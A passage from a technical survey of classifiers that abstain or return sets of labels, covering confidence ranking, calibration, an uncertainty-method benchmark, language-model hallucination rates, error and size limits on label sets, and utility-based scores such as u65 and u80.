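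If the classifier mistakenly ranks the fourth group above the third, accuracy drops to 79.3% and the gap grows to 20.7 points. The ranking error is the difference between the two accuracies, 8 points. Bayes noise, which the theorem measures over the images the classifier answers, also rises to 20.7 points. Together these two terms come to 28.7 points, more than the true gap, because the theorem gives an upper bound. Reading its five terms as shares of the gap would count some of it twice.

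To test this account, Rabanser and Papernot varied one source of the gap at a time. On artificial data shaped like two interleaved crescents, they increased the overlap between the classes and, separately, replaced a small neural network with a model that could draw only straight boundaries. Both changes widened the gap. It was also wider for photographs whose human labellers disagreed, and for smaller networks on CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs. The gap also grew when the test images were corrupted or came from a different hospital.

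They then tested two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of small language models, on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The last column below shows each E-AURC divided by the value that random scores would give at the same accuracy.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | Share of the random-score value |
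|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |

Rabanser and Papernot rightly take the fall in E-AURC as evidence that more capacity narrows the gap. The last column suggests that the larger model narrowed it by getting more answers right. Relative to chance, its confidence scores were no better than the smaller model's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

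Question difficulty mattered far more. For the smaller model, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random scores give at most about 0.37, whatever the accuracy, so the model's confidence on the noisiest quarter was almost useless for deciding when to refuse. The split was based on agreement between people and language models, which probably picks out hard questions as well as ambiguous ones.

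### Why rescaling confidence rarely helps

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Many neural networks are overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities, with T chosen to fit held-out examples. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

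This can fix calibration and leave the refusals as they were. If every confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.90 and every 0.90 becomes 0.75, the order of the inputs is the same, and so is the curve. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes the order. With more, it sometimes can. Setting T = 2 amounts to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling so that they sum to one:

| Image | Probabilities for A to E | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
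|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another image | 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Flattening the probabilities drops the running example's top probability below the other image's, because more of the running example's remaining probability is on unlikely labels, which gain the most. Two images can swap order this way only if their top probabilities are similar and their remaining probabilities are spread differently. The swap doesn't necessarily rank the image more likely to be classified correctly first.

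In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three sizes of network, temperature scaling improved calibration but left E-AURC almost unchanged. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced E-AURC the most. Some other calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all scores in a range with one value, so the classifier can no longer rank the inputs within that range.

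Another way to test confidence scores is to train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence ranking can be improved. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network for this purpose on the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it did little better than the confidence scores. On CIFAR-100, it clearly beat the confidence of a plain network, with or without temperature scaling, but not that of the ensemble. On the car photographs, it also beat every confidence score except the ensemble's.

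Good calibration doesn't imply a good ranking either. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) give the example of a model that reports the overall frequency of a disease for every patient. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a doctor choose whom to refer because they are all the same. Calibration still matters when the threshold is derived from a cost, as in Chow's rule, which compares confidence with a fixed number. It also matters when a doctor uses the probability itself. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, "no cancer" is the likelier answer, but the 30% may change the treatment. Fisch and colleagues therefore train a selector that withholds predictions whose probabilities seem unreliable, and it can let through a prediction near 0.5 if that probability seems reliable. Across their tasks, this cut calibration error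 by 18–25% compared with abstaining when confidence is low.

### A benchmark of 23 methods

The comparisons so far each tested a few methods. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared 23 under one protocol, using a software package of the same name. Their main test used ImageNet and a standard network, ResNet50, with three runs per method. To test refusal, they ranked images by total uncertainty and measured the area under the accuracy curve. To test detection of unfamiliar images, they used epistemic uncertainty and measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random ImageNet one. The unfamiliar images in the table are close-ups of textures and photographs of wildlife.

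| Method | Refusal: area under accuracy curve | Unfamiliar images: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper (a credal set built from an ensemble) | 0.930 | 0.828 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.761 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.902 | 0.733 |
| EDL (evidential) | 0.907 | 0.743 |
| PostNet (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.564 |

For refusal, the deep ensemble beats the single network by only 0.8 points of accuracy, averaged over all answer rates. Some of that lead may come from more accurate labelling, which also raises this measure. Ensemble methods took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 for a single network. BatchEnsemble and SubEnsemble save computation by sharing most of the network between members, but both did worse than the single network on both tasks.

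Ensembles justify their extra computation more clearly on unfamiliar images, where members that agree on familiar data can disagree. The advantage depends on how unfamiliar the images are. On collections chosen to resemble ImageNet's categories, the deep ensemble scored 0.783, the single network 0.777, and the best credal method 0.806.

Evidential methods try to get the same information from one network by training it to output a distribution over possible label probabilities. Hofman and colleagues found them among the weakest methods on both tasks, and PostNet scored 0.564, not far above chance. These results add to earlier criticism that such networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

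Temperature scaling lowered the refusal score on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914 but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.993 to 0.994. Ranking images by total uncertainty may explain part of the difference. If that measure depends on all 1,000 label probabilities, changing the temperature can reorder the images more than it could if they were ranked by top probability alone.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of method. In a second experiment, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognise images from CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.90 with a measure of disagreement based on entropy, which uses all the probabilities, but 0.80 with one based only on the top label, which is zero whenever all members choose the same label. Both scores gave the same result for refusal.

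### How often language models guess

Many language models give users no confidence score, so testers look at what the models do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

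The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at a setting labelled "high", so the figures are not quite comparable.

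A rate of 59% means that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. The share of its answers that are wrong also depends on how many questions it gets right. If a model with this rate gets 60 of 100 questions right, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so 28% of its answers are wrong. If it gets only 30 right, it gives about 41 wrong answers, and 58% of its answers are wrong. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct, and it counts a wrong answer as a guess even when the model's confidence in it is high.

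A model can reach a rate of zero by declining every question. On one 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The firm therefore also publishes an index that it says rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as right scores zero. This matches the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. GPT-6 Astra led that leaderboard with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1's high accuracy made up for frequent wrong guesses, since it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or roughly seven in ten of those it did not get right.

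Both figures describe only the point on the curve where the model operates. A high hallucination rate can come from a poor ranking, in which case the model needs confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. It can also come from a good ranking with too low a threshold, which different instructions might correct. To identify the cause, a tester would need the model's confidence in every answer, including those it would have withheld.

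## Choosing a label set by limiting its size or its error

A set-valued classifier must choose which labels to return. A larger set is less likely to miss the correct label, so a designer can limit either the set's size or its error probability and then minimize the other. Chzhen and colleagues fit most earlier proposals into one framework built on this idea. Either limit can hold for every input or only on average, which gives four problems.

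### The optimal rule under each limit

Suppose we know the probability p_k that each label k is the true label for an input. The probability that a set S misses the true label is then one minus the sum of p_k over the labels in S.

If a set can hold at most k labels, the best choice is the k most probable labels, known as the top k. In the running example, the top 2 are A and B, and they miss the true label 20% of the time.

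To keep the error on every input at or below ε, the labels in the set must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. Adding labels from most to least probable until the total reaches 1 − ε gives the smallest such set. In the running example with ε = 0.10, A and B total only 0.80, but adding C brings the total to 0.92, so the set is {A, B, C}. This is also a top-k rule, but k varies from input to input.

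Limits on averages are easier to solve by first putting a price λ on each returned label, with a missed true label costing 1. The expected cost of returning S is

1 − Σ p_k + λ|S| = 1 + Σ (λ − p_k), summing over the labels in S.

A label lowers this cost if its probability is above λ and raises it if its probability is below λ. The best set therefore contains every label whose probability reaches λ, and one threshold serves all inputs. At λ = 0.10, where ten extra labels cost as much as one error, the running example gives {A, B, C}. (The per-input limit of 0.10 gave the same set by coincidence. There, 0.10 limited the total probability of the labels left out. Here, it is the least probability that a single label needs.)

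The same threshold rule solves both problems with averaged limits. Suppose the threshold is set so that the average set size equals its limit. The rule minimises the error rate plus the threshold times the average set size, so no other rule with sets no larger on average can have a lower error rate. The same argument with size and error swapped covers a limit on average error. Sadinle and colleagues prove this second case with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, and call the results least ambiguous sets. If many labels have probabilities exactly at the threshold, the classifier may have to include only some of them to meet the limit exactly.

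We can compare the four limits using the clinic example from the section on rejection rules, which has four equally common groups of images. The table shows how many labels each rule returns for each group.

| Label probabilities, highest first | At most 2 labels per image | At most 2 labels on average | At most 10% error per image | At most 10% error on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
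| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.74, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average size** | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| **Average error** | 11.25% | 7.75% | 6.25% | 9.5% |

Limiting the average set size produces about a third fewer errors than always returning the top 2 labels, with the same total number of labels, because easy images get fewer labels and hard ones get more. Limiting the average error gives the smallest sets, but the error rate on the third group is 18%.

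### Choosing between the limits

The benefit of limiting the average set size, rather than the size of every set, depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and there is none if all inputs are equally ambiguous. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, give an example in which a third of the inputs have one possible label, a third have two equally likely labels and a third have three. Always returning the two most likely labels misses the true label for one input in nine. Sets that average two labels never miss it, because each can have one, two or three labels as needed.

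A limit on average set size suits a fixed budget, for instance when a specialist must run a test for each candidate diagnosis, but it doesn't limit the size of any single set. In *A two-head loss function for deep Average-K classification*, Garcin, Servajean and colleagues (2023) trained a network on plant photographs to return an average of five species per photograph. For some photographs of rare species, it returned about 50.

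Chzhen and colleagues therefore also consider combined limits. To limit both the average set size and the size of each set, the classifier applies a threshold and then keeps at most the k most probable labels in each set. Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet. For example, the clinic can't have both at most two labels per image and at most 10% error on average, because the two most probable labels are the best possible pair for each image, and these pairs miss 11.25% of true labels.

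The survey's formula for limiting both average and per-input error keeps only the labels that both rules select, which can break the per-input limit. With a threshold of 0.20 and a per-input limit of 10%, the running example would get {A, B}, which has an error of 20%. Keeping every label that either rule selects satisfies both limits.

In *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2024) keep the penalty on set size but train a second model to choose k for each input. The penalty need not rise by the same amount with each added label. In their experiments it grew with the logarithm of the set size, so going from one label to two added more to the penalty than going from nine to ten.

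### What data each rule needs

A real classifier has only estimated probabilities, and the rules differ in how much more they need.

- **Top k** needs no further data. It doesn't even need accurate probabilities, as long as they put the labels in the right order.
- **A per-input error limit** needs no further data in theory. In practice the probabilities must be accurate, and correcting them takes labelled examples.
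- **An average size limit** needs unlabelled examples. For an average of two labels, the designer runs the classifier on, say, 1,000 images, sorts all 5,000 label probabilities from highest to lowest, and puts the threshold between the 2,000th and the 2,001st.
- **An average error limit** needs labelled examples. For a limit of 10% and 1,000 labelled images, the designer sorts the probabilities that the classifier gave to the true labels and uses the 900th highest as the threshold. (Conformal prediction adjusts this rank slightly to guarantee the limit for a finite sample.)

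A fixed penalty per label needs no extra data either, but the set size and error rate it will produce are hard to predict. The limits on average size and average error both depend on the mix of inputs. If the clinic begins to receive harder images, a threshold chosen on the old ones will no longer give the intended average.

### The 2021 experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet and PlantCLEF2015 (plant photographs). For ImageNet they used ResNet-152, a network design from 2015, so the set sizes are out of date.

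They first checked whether the rules stayed within their limits on ImageNet. Nobody can measure the error rate on a single photograph with only one label, so they measured it for each of the 1,000 categories. With the network's original probabilities, many categories exceeded the limit that was supposed to hold for every input. Temperature scaling reduced the excess but did not remove it. Adding a safety margin to the required total probability brought roughly 90% of the categories within the limit.

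Error rates by category are an imperfect substitute for error rates on each input. If condition E had a probability of 0.03 on every image, a classifier could leave it out of every set and miss all patients with E, while keeping the error on each image below 10%. A category's error rate can therefore exceed the limit even if no single input's does. Separate evidence comes from PlantCLEF2015, where sets built under the per-input limit were sometimes smaller on average than sets built under an average limit of the same value. This could not happen with accurate probabilities, because any classifier that meets the limit on every input also meets it on average. The network's probabilities were therefore probably wrong.

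The averaged limits were easier to meet, especially the one on size. The researchers limited either the average set size to five labels or the average error to 5%, chose each threshold from samples of different sizes, and repeated this ten times. The average size settled close to its limit with few images. The average error varied more between repetitions, needed more images to settle, and tended to be too high when the sample was small. One reason is that each image contributes 1,000 probabilities when the limit is on size, but only the probability of its true label when the limit is on error.

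On all three datasets, limiting the average size gave fewer errors than returning the same number of labels every time. On MNIST, the per-input error limit reached a very low error rate with fewer than two labels on average. On ImageNet, strict error limits produced sets averaging far more than ten labels, too many to be useful in most cases. These sets also made more errors than top-k sets of the same average size.

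Sets can become this large because a network with 1,000 labels may spread a little probability over hundreds of them. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.80 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.20 equally. Limiting the error for this input to 5% requires a set of 751 labels, while a threshold of 0.10 on each label's probability returns only the top label.

### Newer tests

More recent studies have repeated parts of these experiments. Many add labels in order of probability, as the per-input rule does, but choose the required total probability on labelled examples so that the average error meets the target. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reports that such sets, with a 5% average error on ImageNet, contained 3.8 labels on average for ResNet-152 and 9.9 for the smaller ResNet-34. These sets are much smaller than the survey's strict sets but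 lack their guarantee for each input. Their size also still depends on how a network spreads its probabilities. In tests on medical images, *LATA* (2026) found that softening the probabilities enlarged these sets but hardly changed the size of threshold sets.

Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, measured differences in coverage between groups of images, which an average can hide. They ran nine ImageNet networks, including several newer than the survey's, and sorted the images by how much a little random noise changed each network's output. Images whose output changed a lot tended to be harder. They then divided the sorted images into equal groups and recorded the largest difference between any group's coverage and the 90% target.

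For the threshold rule, this difference averaged 30 percentage points. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a difference of more than 10 points must be a shortfall, and the worst group's coverage averaged only about 60%. For the most accurate network, which named 88.5% of images correctly, the worst group's coverage was 47%. Such a network almost reaches 90% coverage with one label per image, so the threshold rule adds few labels, even on hard images. For the compromise rule, the difference averaged 6.5 points.

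A limit on the error rate for each input would prevent such shortfalls, but no method can guarantee one for every possible data distribution without returning uselessly large sets. Jang and Lee instead set a separate threshold for each group of similarly difficult inputs, which cut the average difference for the threshold rule to 5 points.

### Rare labels

A limit on average error can also allow a high error rate for patients with a rare condition. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two labels, one of which accounts for 95% of cases. A single measurement follows a bell curve for each label, and the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart. A threshold of 0.5 returns exactly one label for each input. Overall coverage is 96%, but it is only 32% for cases with the rare label, compared with 99% for cases with the common one.

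Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (*Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, 2026) found the same pattern with real photographs. They tested top-5 sets, sets averaging five labels and sets whose average error was limited to 10%, but not the plain per-input error rule. One of their datasets, Pl@ntNet-300K, has 1,081 plant species, some with only a few images. The table shows coverage for a ResNet-50 network with ordinary training.

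| Rule | All images | Average over species | Species with 1–5 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 96.1% | 68.5% | 30.9% |
| Five labels on average | 96.4% | 74.3% | 41.7% |
| 10% error on average | 90.0% | 55.9% | 24.4% |

The error limit held exactly over all images, but the sets left out the correct label for three quarters of the photographs of the rarest species. The limit did not hold on BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of images of insects and other arthropods, where coverage was 87.1% instead of 90%. The images used to choose the threshold contained a different mix of species from the test images.

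Sadinle and colleagues address this by limiting the error separately for each label. The optimal rule then has one threshold per label and still produces the smallest sets on average for the given error limits. But setting each threshold requires examples with that label, and four photographs of a species are hardly enough.

Changing how the network is trained can also raise coverage for rare species. Kasa and colleagues add up the network's outputs for two images of one species and one image of another, and train the network to identify the species that occurs twice. With the 10% average error limit, this raised coverage for the rarest species from 24% to 42%. Garcin and colleagues train the network to treat likely alternatives as correct answers alongside the recorded label. With sets averaging ten labels, this raised coverage for species with fewer than 20 training images from 47% to 76%.

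### Empty sets

Of the rules above, only those with a threshold can return an empty set. Top-k rules always return at least one label, as do rules with a per-input error limit below 100%.

An empty set counts as an error but has size zero, so an averaged rule can return empty sets to lower the average size when the error limit allows it. If the clinic accepted errors on 35% of its images, the threshold would be 0.74. The first three groups would get one label each and the running example would get none. The average size would be 0.75 and the error rate 34.5%.

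Much stricter limits have the same effect when a classifier is very accurate. On handwritten digits, where a good network is wrong less than 1% of the time, a 5% error limit leaves at least 4% of the images with no label. Images with the lowest top probability lose their labels first, though these are the ones for which a user would most want to see the alternatives.

An empty set means only that no label reached the threshold. Sadinle and colleagues describe several possible causes. The error limit may be loose for labels that are easy to tell apart, or the input may be ambiguous or an anomaly that fits none of the labels. A doctor should therefore not read an empty set as evidence that the patient has none of the five conditions. It is safer to treat it as a refusal and look at the underlying probabilities.

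The simplest way to fix an empty set is to return the most probable label instead, as Cortes and colleagues do. This never lowers coverage, and Sadinle and colleagues prove that it adds little to the average set size if empty sets are rare. However, returning a single label makes an ambiguous input look clear.

The alternative is to lower the thresholds. With L labels, the highest probability is at least 1/L, so a single threshold of 1/L or less guarantees that every set contains at least one label. That limit is 0.20 for five conditions but 0.001 for 1,000 categories, which could produce very large sets. If each label has its own threshold, the guarantee holds as long as the thresholds add up to no more than one. Sadinle and colleagues lower the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the label whose lower threshold increases the average set size least.

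They tried this on handwritten digits from postal codes, starting with a coverage target of 95% for each digit. After the repair, the sets averaged 1.27 labels and had 98% coverage. An abstaining classifier with the same coverage averaged 2.09 labels, counting each refusal as all ten digits. Many of the images that received several labels only after the repair were also ambiguous to the human eye. Filling the empty sets with the most probable digit would have hidden this ambiguity.

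## Choosing a label set by how useful it is

The decision-theoretic approach chooses a label set by how useful it is to the person who receives it, which a limit on size or error does not measure. The designer assigns a utility to each set for each possible true label, and the classifier returns the set with the highest expected utility under its label probabilities.

In most versions, a set that misses the true label is worth 0, and a set of s labels that contains it is worth g(s). A correct single label is worth 1, and larger sets are worth less. If P(S) is the total probability of the labels in S, the expected value of returning S is

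g(s) · P(S).

If a correct pair is worth 0.65, for instance, {A, B} in the running example has an expected value of 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, slightly more than the 0.50 for A alone. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about g.

### F-measures

Del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, took g from information retrieval, the study of search engines. A good search returns the relevant documents and few others, and a good label set contains the true label and few others. Retrieval researchers measure precision, the share of returned items that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant items that the search returned. A correct set of s labels has a precision of 1/s and a recall of 1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 2/(1 + s). The general form is

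g(s) = (1 + β²)/(β² + s),

where a larger β gives recall more weight. A correct pair is worth 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 5.

Mortier and colleagues show the effect of β on a badly written 2, which their classifier ranked third, behind 9 and 3. At β = 1 it returned {9, 3} and missed the true digit. At β = 2 it returned {9, 3, 2}, and at β = 5 it returned six digits.

### Discounted accuracy and the two doctors

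The simplest choice, g(s) = 1/s, is called discounted accuracy. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives it from a betting game. A bookmaker accepts bets only on single labels and pays 1 for a correct one, so a classifier with a set of k labels must bet on one of them, which it may choose at random. If the set contains the true label, betting on all k equally often earns 1/k on average, whichever label is true. Any other strategy bets on some label less often, and earns less than 1/k on average if that label is the true one. Discounted accuracy therefore scores a correct set by the highest average payoff the classifier can guarantee.

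Zaffalon and his co-authors then explain why this score undervalues cautious classifiers. Suppose one doctor diagnoses patients as healthy or ill by tossing a coin, and another always answers "healthy or ill". Both have an average discounted accuracy of 0.5, although only the second admits to knowing nothing. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) adds a hospital whose profit is proportional to the score. The first doctor brings in 1 or 0 per patient, and the second always brings in 0.5. A manager who dislikes risk would pay more for the second doctor.

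Discounted accuracy also never favors a set over the single most likely label. The expected value of a set is the average probability of its labels, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely one. The value g(s) must be above 1/s for sets of every size to have a chance of being chosen, and how far above depends on how risk-averse the user is.

This argument weakens as the number of predictions grows. Zaffalon and colleagues show that good and bad luck average out over many predictions, which shrinks the advantage of cautious classifiers. A hospital that cares only about its yearly total therefore has little reason to value steadiness compared with a patient who gets one diagnosis.

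### u65 and u80

The two most common scores set the value of a correct pair at 0.65 and 0.80, and take their names from those numbers. *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012), a later article by Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, describes such scores as having an objective part and a part that reflects risk aversion. The objective part is the discounted accuracy, z = 1/s for a correct set and 0 for a wrong one. A quadratic curve then converts z into a value:

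u65 = 1.6z − 0.6z²

u80 = 2.2z − 1.2z²

Both give 0 for a wrong set and 1 for a correct single label. (A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper mistakenly swaps the two formulas.) The table shows the expected value of each candidate set in the running example, with the best in bold.

| Set | Probability | Discounted accuracy | u65 | F1 | u80 | F-measure, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
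| A, B | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.52** | **0.53** | **0.64** | 0.770 |
| A, B, C | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.854 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.46 | **0.870** |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.867 |

The same five probabilities therefore lead to one, two or four labels, depending on the score. Corani and Antonucci point out that F1 always lies between u65 and u80, and they take this as a sign that u65 and u80 are both reasonable.

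Under u65, a pair beats the top label alone when the second label is at least 54% (0.35/0.65) as probable as the first. Under u80, 25% is enough. In the running example, B is 60% as probable as A, so the pair narrowly beats A alone under u65. If the network had assigned 0.26 to B and 0.16 to C, the best choice under u65 would have been A alone.

### What a refusal is worth

If a refusal counts as returning the full set, it scores 0.30 under u65 when there are five labels, which corresponds to a refusal cost of 0.70 in Chow's rule. With 1,000 labels it scores only 0.0016, so refusing is almost as bad as being wrong. Suppose a network gives its best guess a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Under u65 it should still return that one guess, which will be wrong 95% of the time. These scores suit problems with few labels, or users who would rather have a poor guess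 than a long list.

Mortier and colleagues propose a family of scores that lets the user set the value of a refusal directly. With K labels,

g(s) = 1 − α((s − 1)/(K − 1))^β.

The full set is worth 1 − α, so α is Chow's refusal cost, and β controls how the value falls as the set grows from one label to the full set. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, correct sets of one to five labels are worth 1, 0.925, 0.85, 0.775 and 0.7. The best set in the running example is then {A, B, C}, with an expected value of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for refusing and 0.50 for answering A. Chow's rule with the same cost would refuse, because it can't return three labels. As β approaches 0, every set larger than one label becomes worth 1 − α, so the best choice is always the top label or the full set, as in Chow's rule. For some combinations of α and β, g(s) is below 1/s at certain sizes, and the classifier never returns sets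 of those sizes.

### Finding the best set quickly

Five labels form 31 non-empty sets, but 1,000 labels form about 10³⁰¹. Mortier and colleagues prove that a classifier with K labels needs to check only K of these sets. All sets of size s have the same g(s), so the best one contains the s most probable labels. The algorithm sorts the labels by probability, adds them one at a time and calculates the set's expected value after each addition.

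The search can usually stop early. If 1/g(s) grows by at least as much with each added label as with the one before, the expected value has a single peak, so the search can end at the first drop. The F-measures, u65 and u80 all meet this condition. In the running example under u65, the expected values for sets of one, two and three labels are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.43, so the search stops at three and returns {A, B}.

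With thousands of labels, calculating the probabilities themselves takes most of the time. Mortier and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One stores the labels in a graph that links similar ones and searches it for probable labels. The other arranges the labels in a tree and explores only promising branches. Neither was reliably better:

- On DMOZ, a collection of texts in 11,939 categories, the graph made predictions 20 times faster and lowered the average F1 only from 40.9% to 40.1%. The tree took less than a hundredth of the time to train, but F1 fell to 22.8%.
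- On protein data with 3,485 classes, the graph saved little time and lowered F1 from 83.9% to 69.8%. A tree that followed a known hierarchy made predictions more than 50 times faster, with an F1 of 81.2%.

### How much the best set gains

Mortier and colleagues also compared the exact search with simpler rules. The table gives average scores as percentages for two of their datasets, including Caltech-256, which contains photographs in 256 categories. Each entry in the top row comes from a search that maximised the score in that column.

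| Rule | Caltech-256, u65 | Caltech-256, β = 5 | DMOZ, u65 | DMOZ, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 81.9 | 89.1 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Top label only | 81.5 | 81.5 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Top 5 | 27.8 | 81.3 | 18.3 | 53.5 |
| Threshold on total probability | 69.7 | 85.6 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Conformal prediction, 10% error | 77.1 | 87.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 |

Under u65, the gain over always returning the top label is less than one percentage point on both datasets, because the score gives so little credit for sets that the classifier seldom benefits from returning them. With β = 5, the gain on Caltech-256 is nearly eight points. Conformal prediction does badly on DMOZ because it is designed to produce sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, not to maximize utility. With thousands of categories and a weak classifier, those sets have to be very large.

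The paper concludes that thresholds on total probability lose little utility in practice, but on Caltech-256 the threshold rule scored 12 points less than the best set under u65. The comparison may understate how well thresholds can do, because the ten values the researchers tried probably did not include a suitable one. A low enough threshold returns only the top label, which would have scored about 81.5.

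In the last column, the search for the highest expected value at β = 5 did worse on DMOZ than returning the top five labels, and slightly worse than returning the top label alone. If the network's probabilities had been accurate, no other rule based on them could have scored higher on average, so they must have been inaccurate. Del Coz and colleagues had already found that the quality of the probabilities determines how good the sets are.

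Mortier and colleagues relate the possible loss in usefulness to the total error in the estimated probabilities. If the estimates for an image differ from the true values by 0.10 in total, the chosen set is worth at most 0.10 less than the best one. This limit is reassuring with five labels, but with 12,000, small errors on each label can add up to a large total.

### Unequal rewards

The scores above treat all wrong labels alike. In 2012, Corani and Antonucci described how to compare sets with single labels as an open problem when some errors are worse than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, give the example of a drone that looks for diseased crops and calls an expert to the farm. If each expert covers one type of plant, the drone still calls the right one when it confuses two tomato diseases.

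Tran and colleagues start from a table of rewards for single answers, with 1 for a correct label and less for a wrong one. They define the value of a set as

(α + (1 − α)/s) × the average reward of its labels.

When wrong labels earn nothing, α = 1.6 gives u65 and α = 2.2 gives u80. They require five properties:

- All values lie between 0 and 1.
- For some label probabilities, a set of several labels is the best choice.
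- The best set of each size contains the best sets of all smaller sizes.
- As sets grow, the best expected value rises to a single peak and then falls.
- Raising α never removes a label from the chosen set.

They prove that all five hold when α is above 1 and below a limit that depends on the rewards. The limit is 3 when the reward for a wrong label is zero.

The search works as before, except that it ranks labels by expected reward instead of probability. Suppose that in the running example one specialist treats both A and C, and that naming either when the other is true earns a reward of 0.5. The expected reward is then 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56 for A, 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.37 for C and 0.30 for B. With α = 1.6, A alone is worth 0.56, {A, C} 0.60 and {A, B, C} 0.57, so the classifier returns {A, C}. This set has a 0.62 probability of containing the true condition, compared with 0.80 for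 {A, B}. It may suit a clinic deciding which specialist to call, but a doctor who wanted a list of conditions to test for would be missing B, the second most likely.

The change of order helps in one of the paper's examples. A network shown a cat gave 0.39 to horse, 0.16 to ship and 0.15 to cat. With equal rewards, the method returned {horse, ship}. When confusing one animal with another earned a reward of 0.25, it returned {horse, cat}. A different network classified the same cat as an aeroplane, and unequal rewards did not correct the error.

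### Results on noisy images

Tran and colleagues tested their method on images of everyday objects, clothing and diseased leaves, adding strong artificial noise to some of them. For each image, they averaged 100 predictions from slightly varied versions of one network and used the average to choose a set of labels. When they trained on clean images and tested on noisy ones, the accuracy of single answers fell by almost 60% for the objects and the leaves. Returning sets recovered part of the lost accuracy, and sets with more than one label contained about two labels on average.

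The average score rose with α on every dataset, but this is weak evidence that the sets became more useful. A higher α raises the value of every correct set of two or more labels, so the score tends to rise even if the sets stay the same. The share of sets that contain the true label also rose, which is better evidence.

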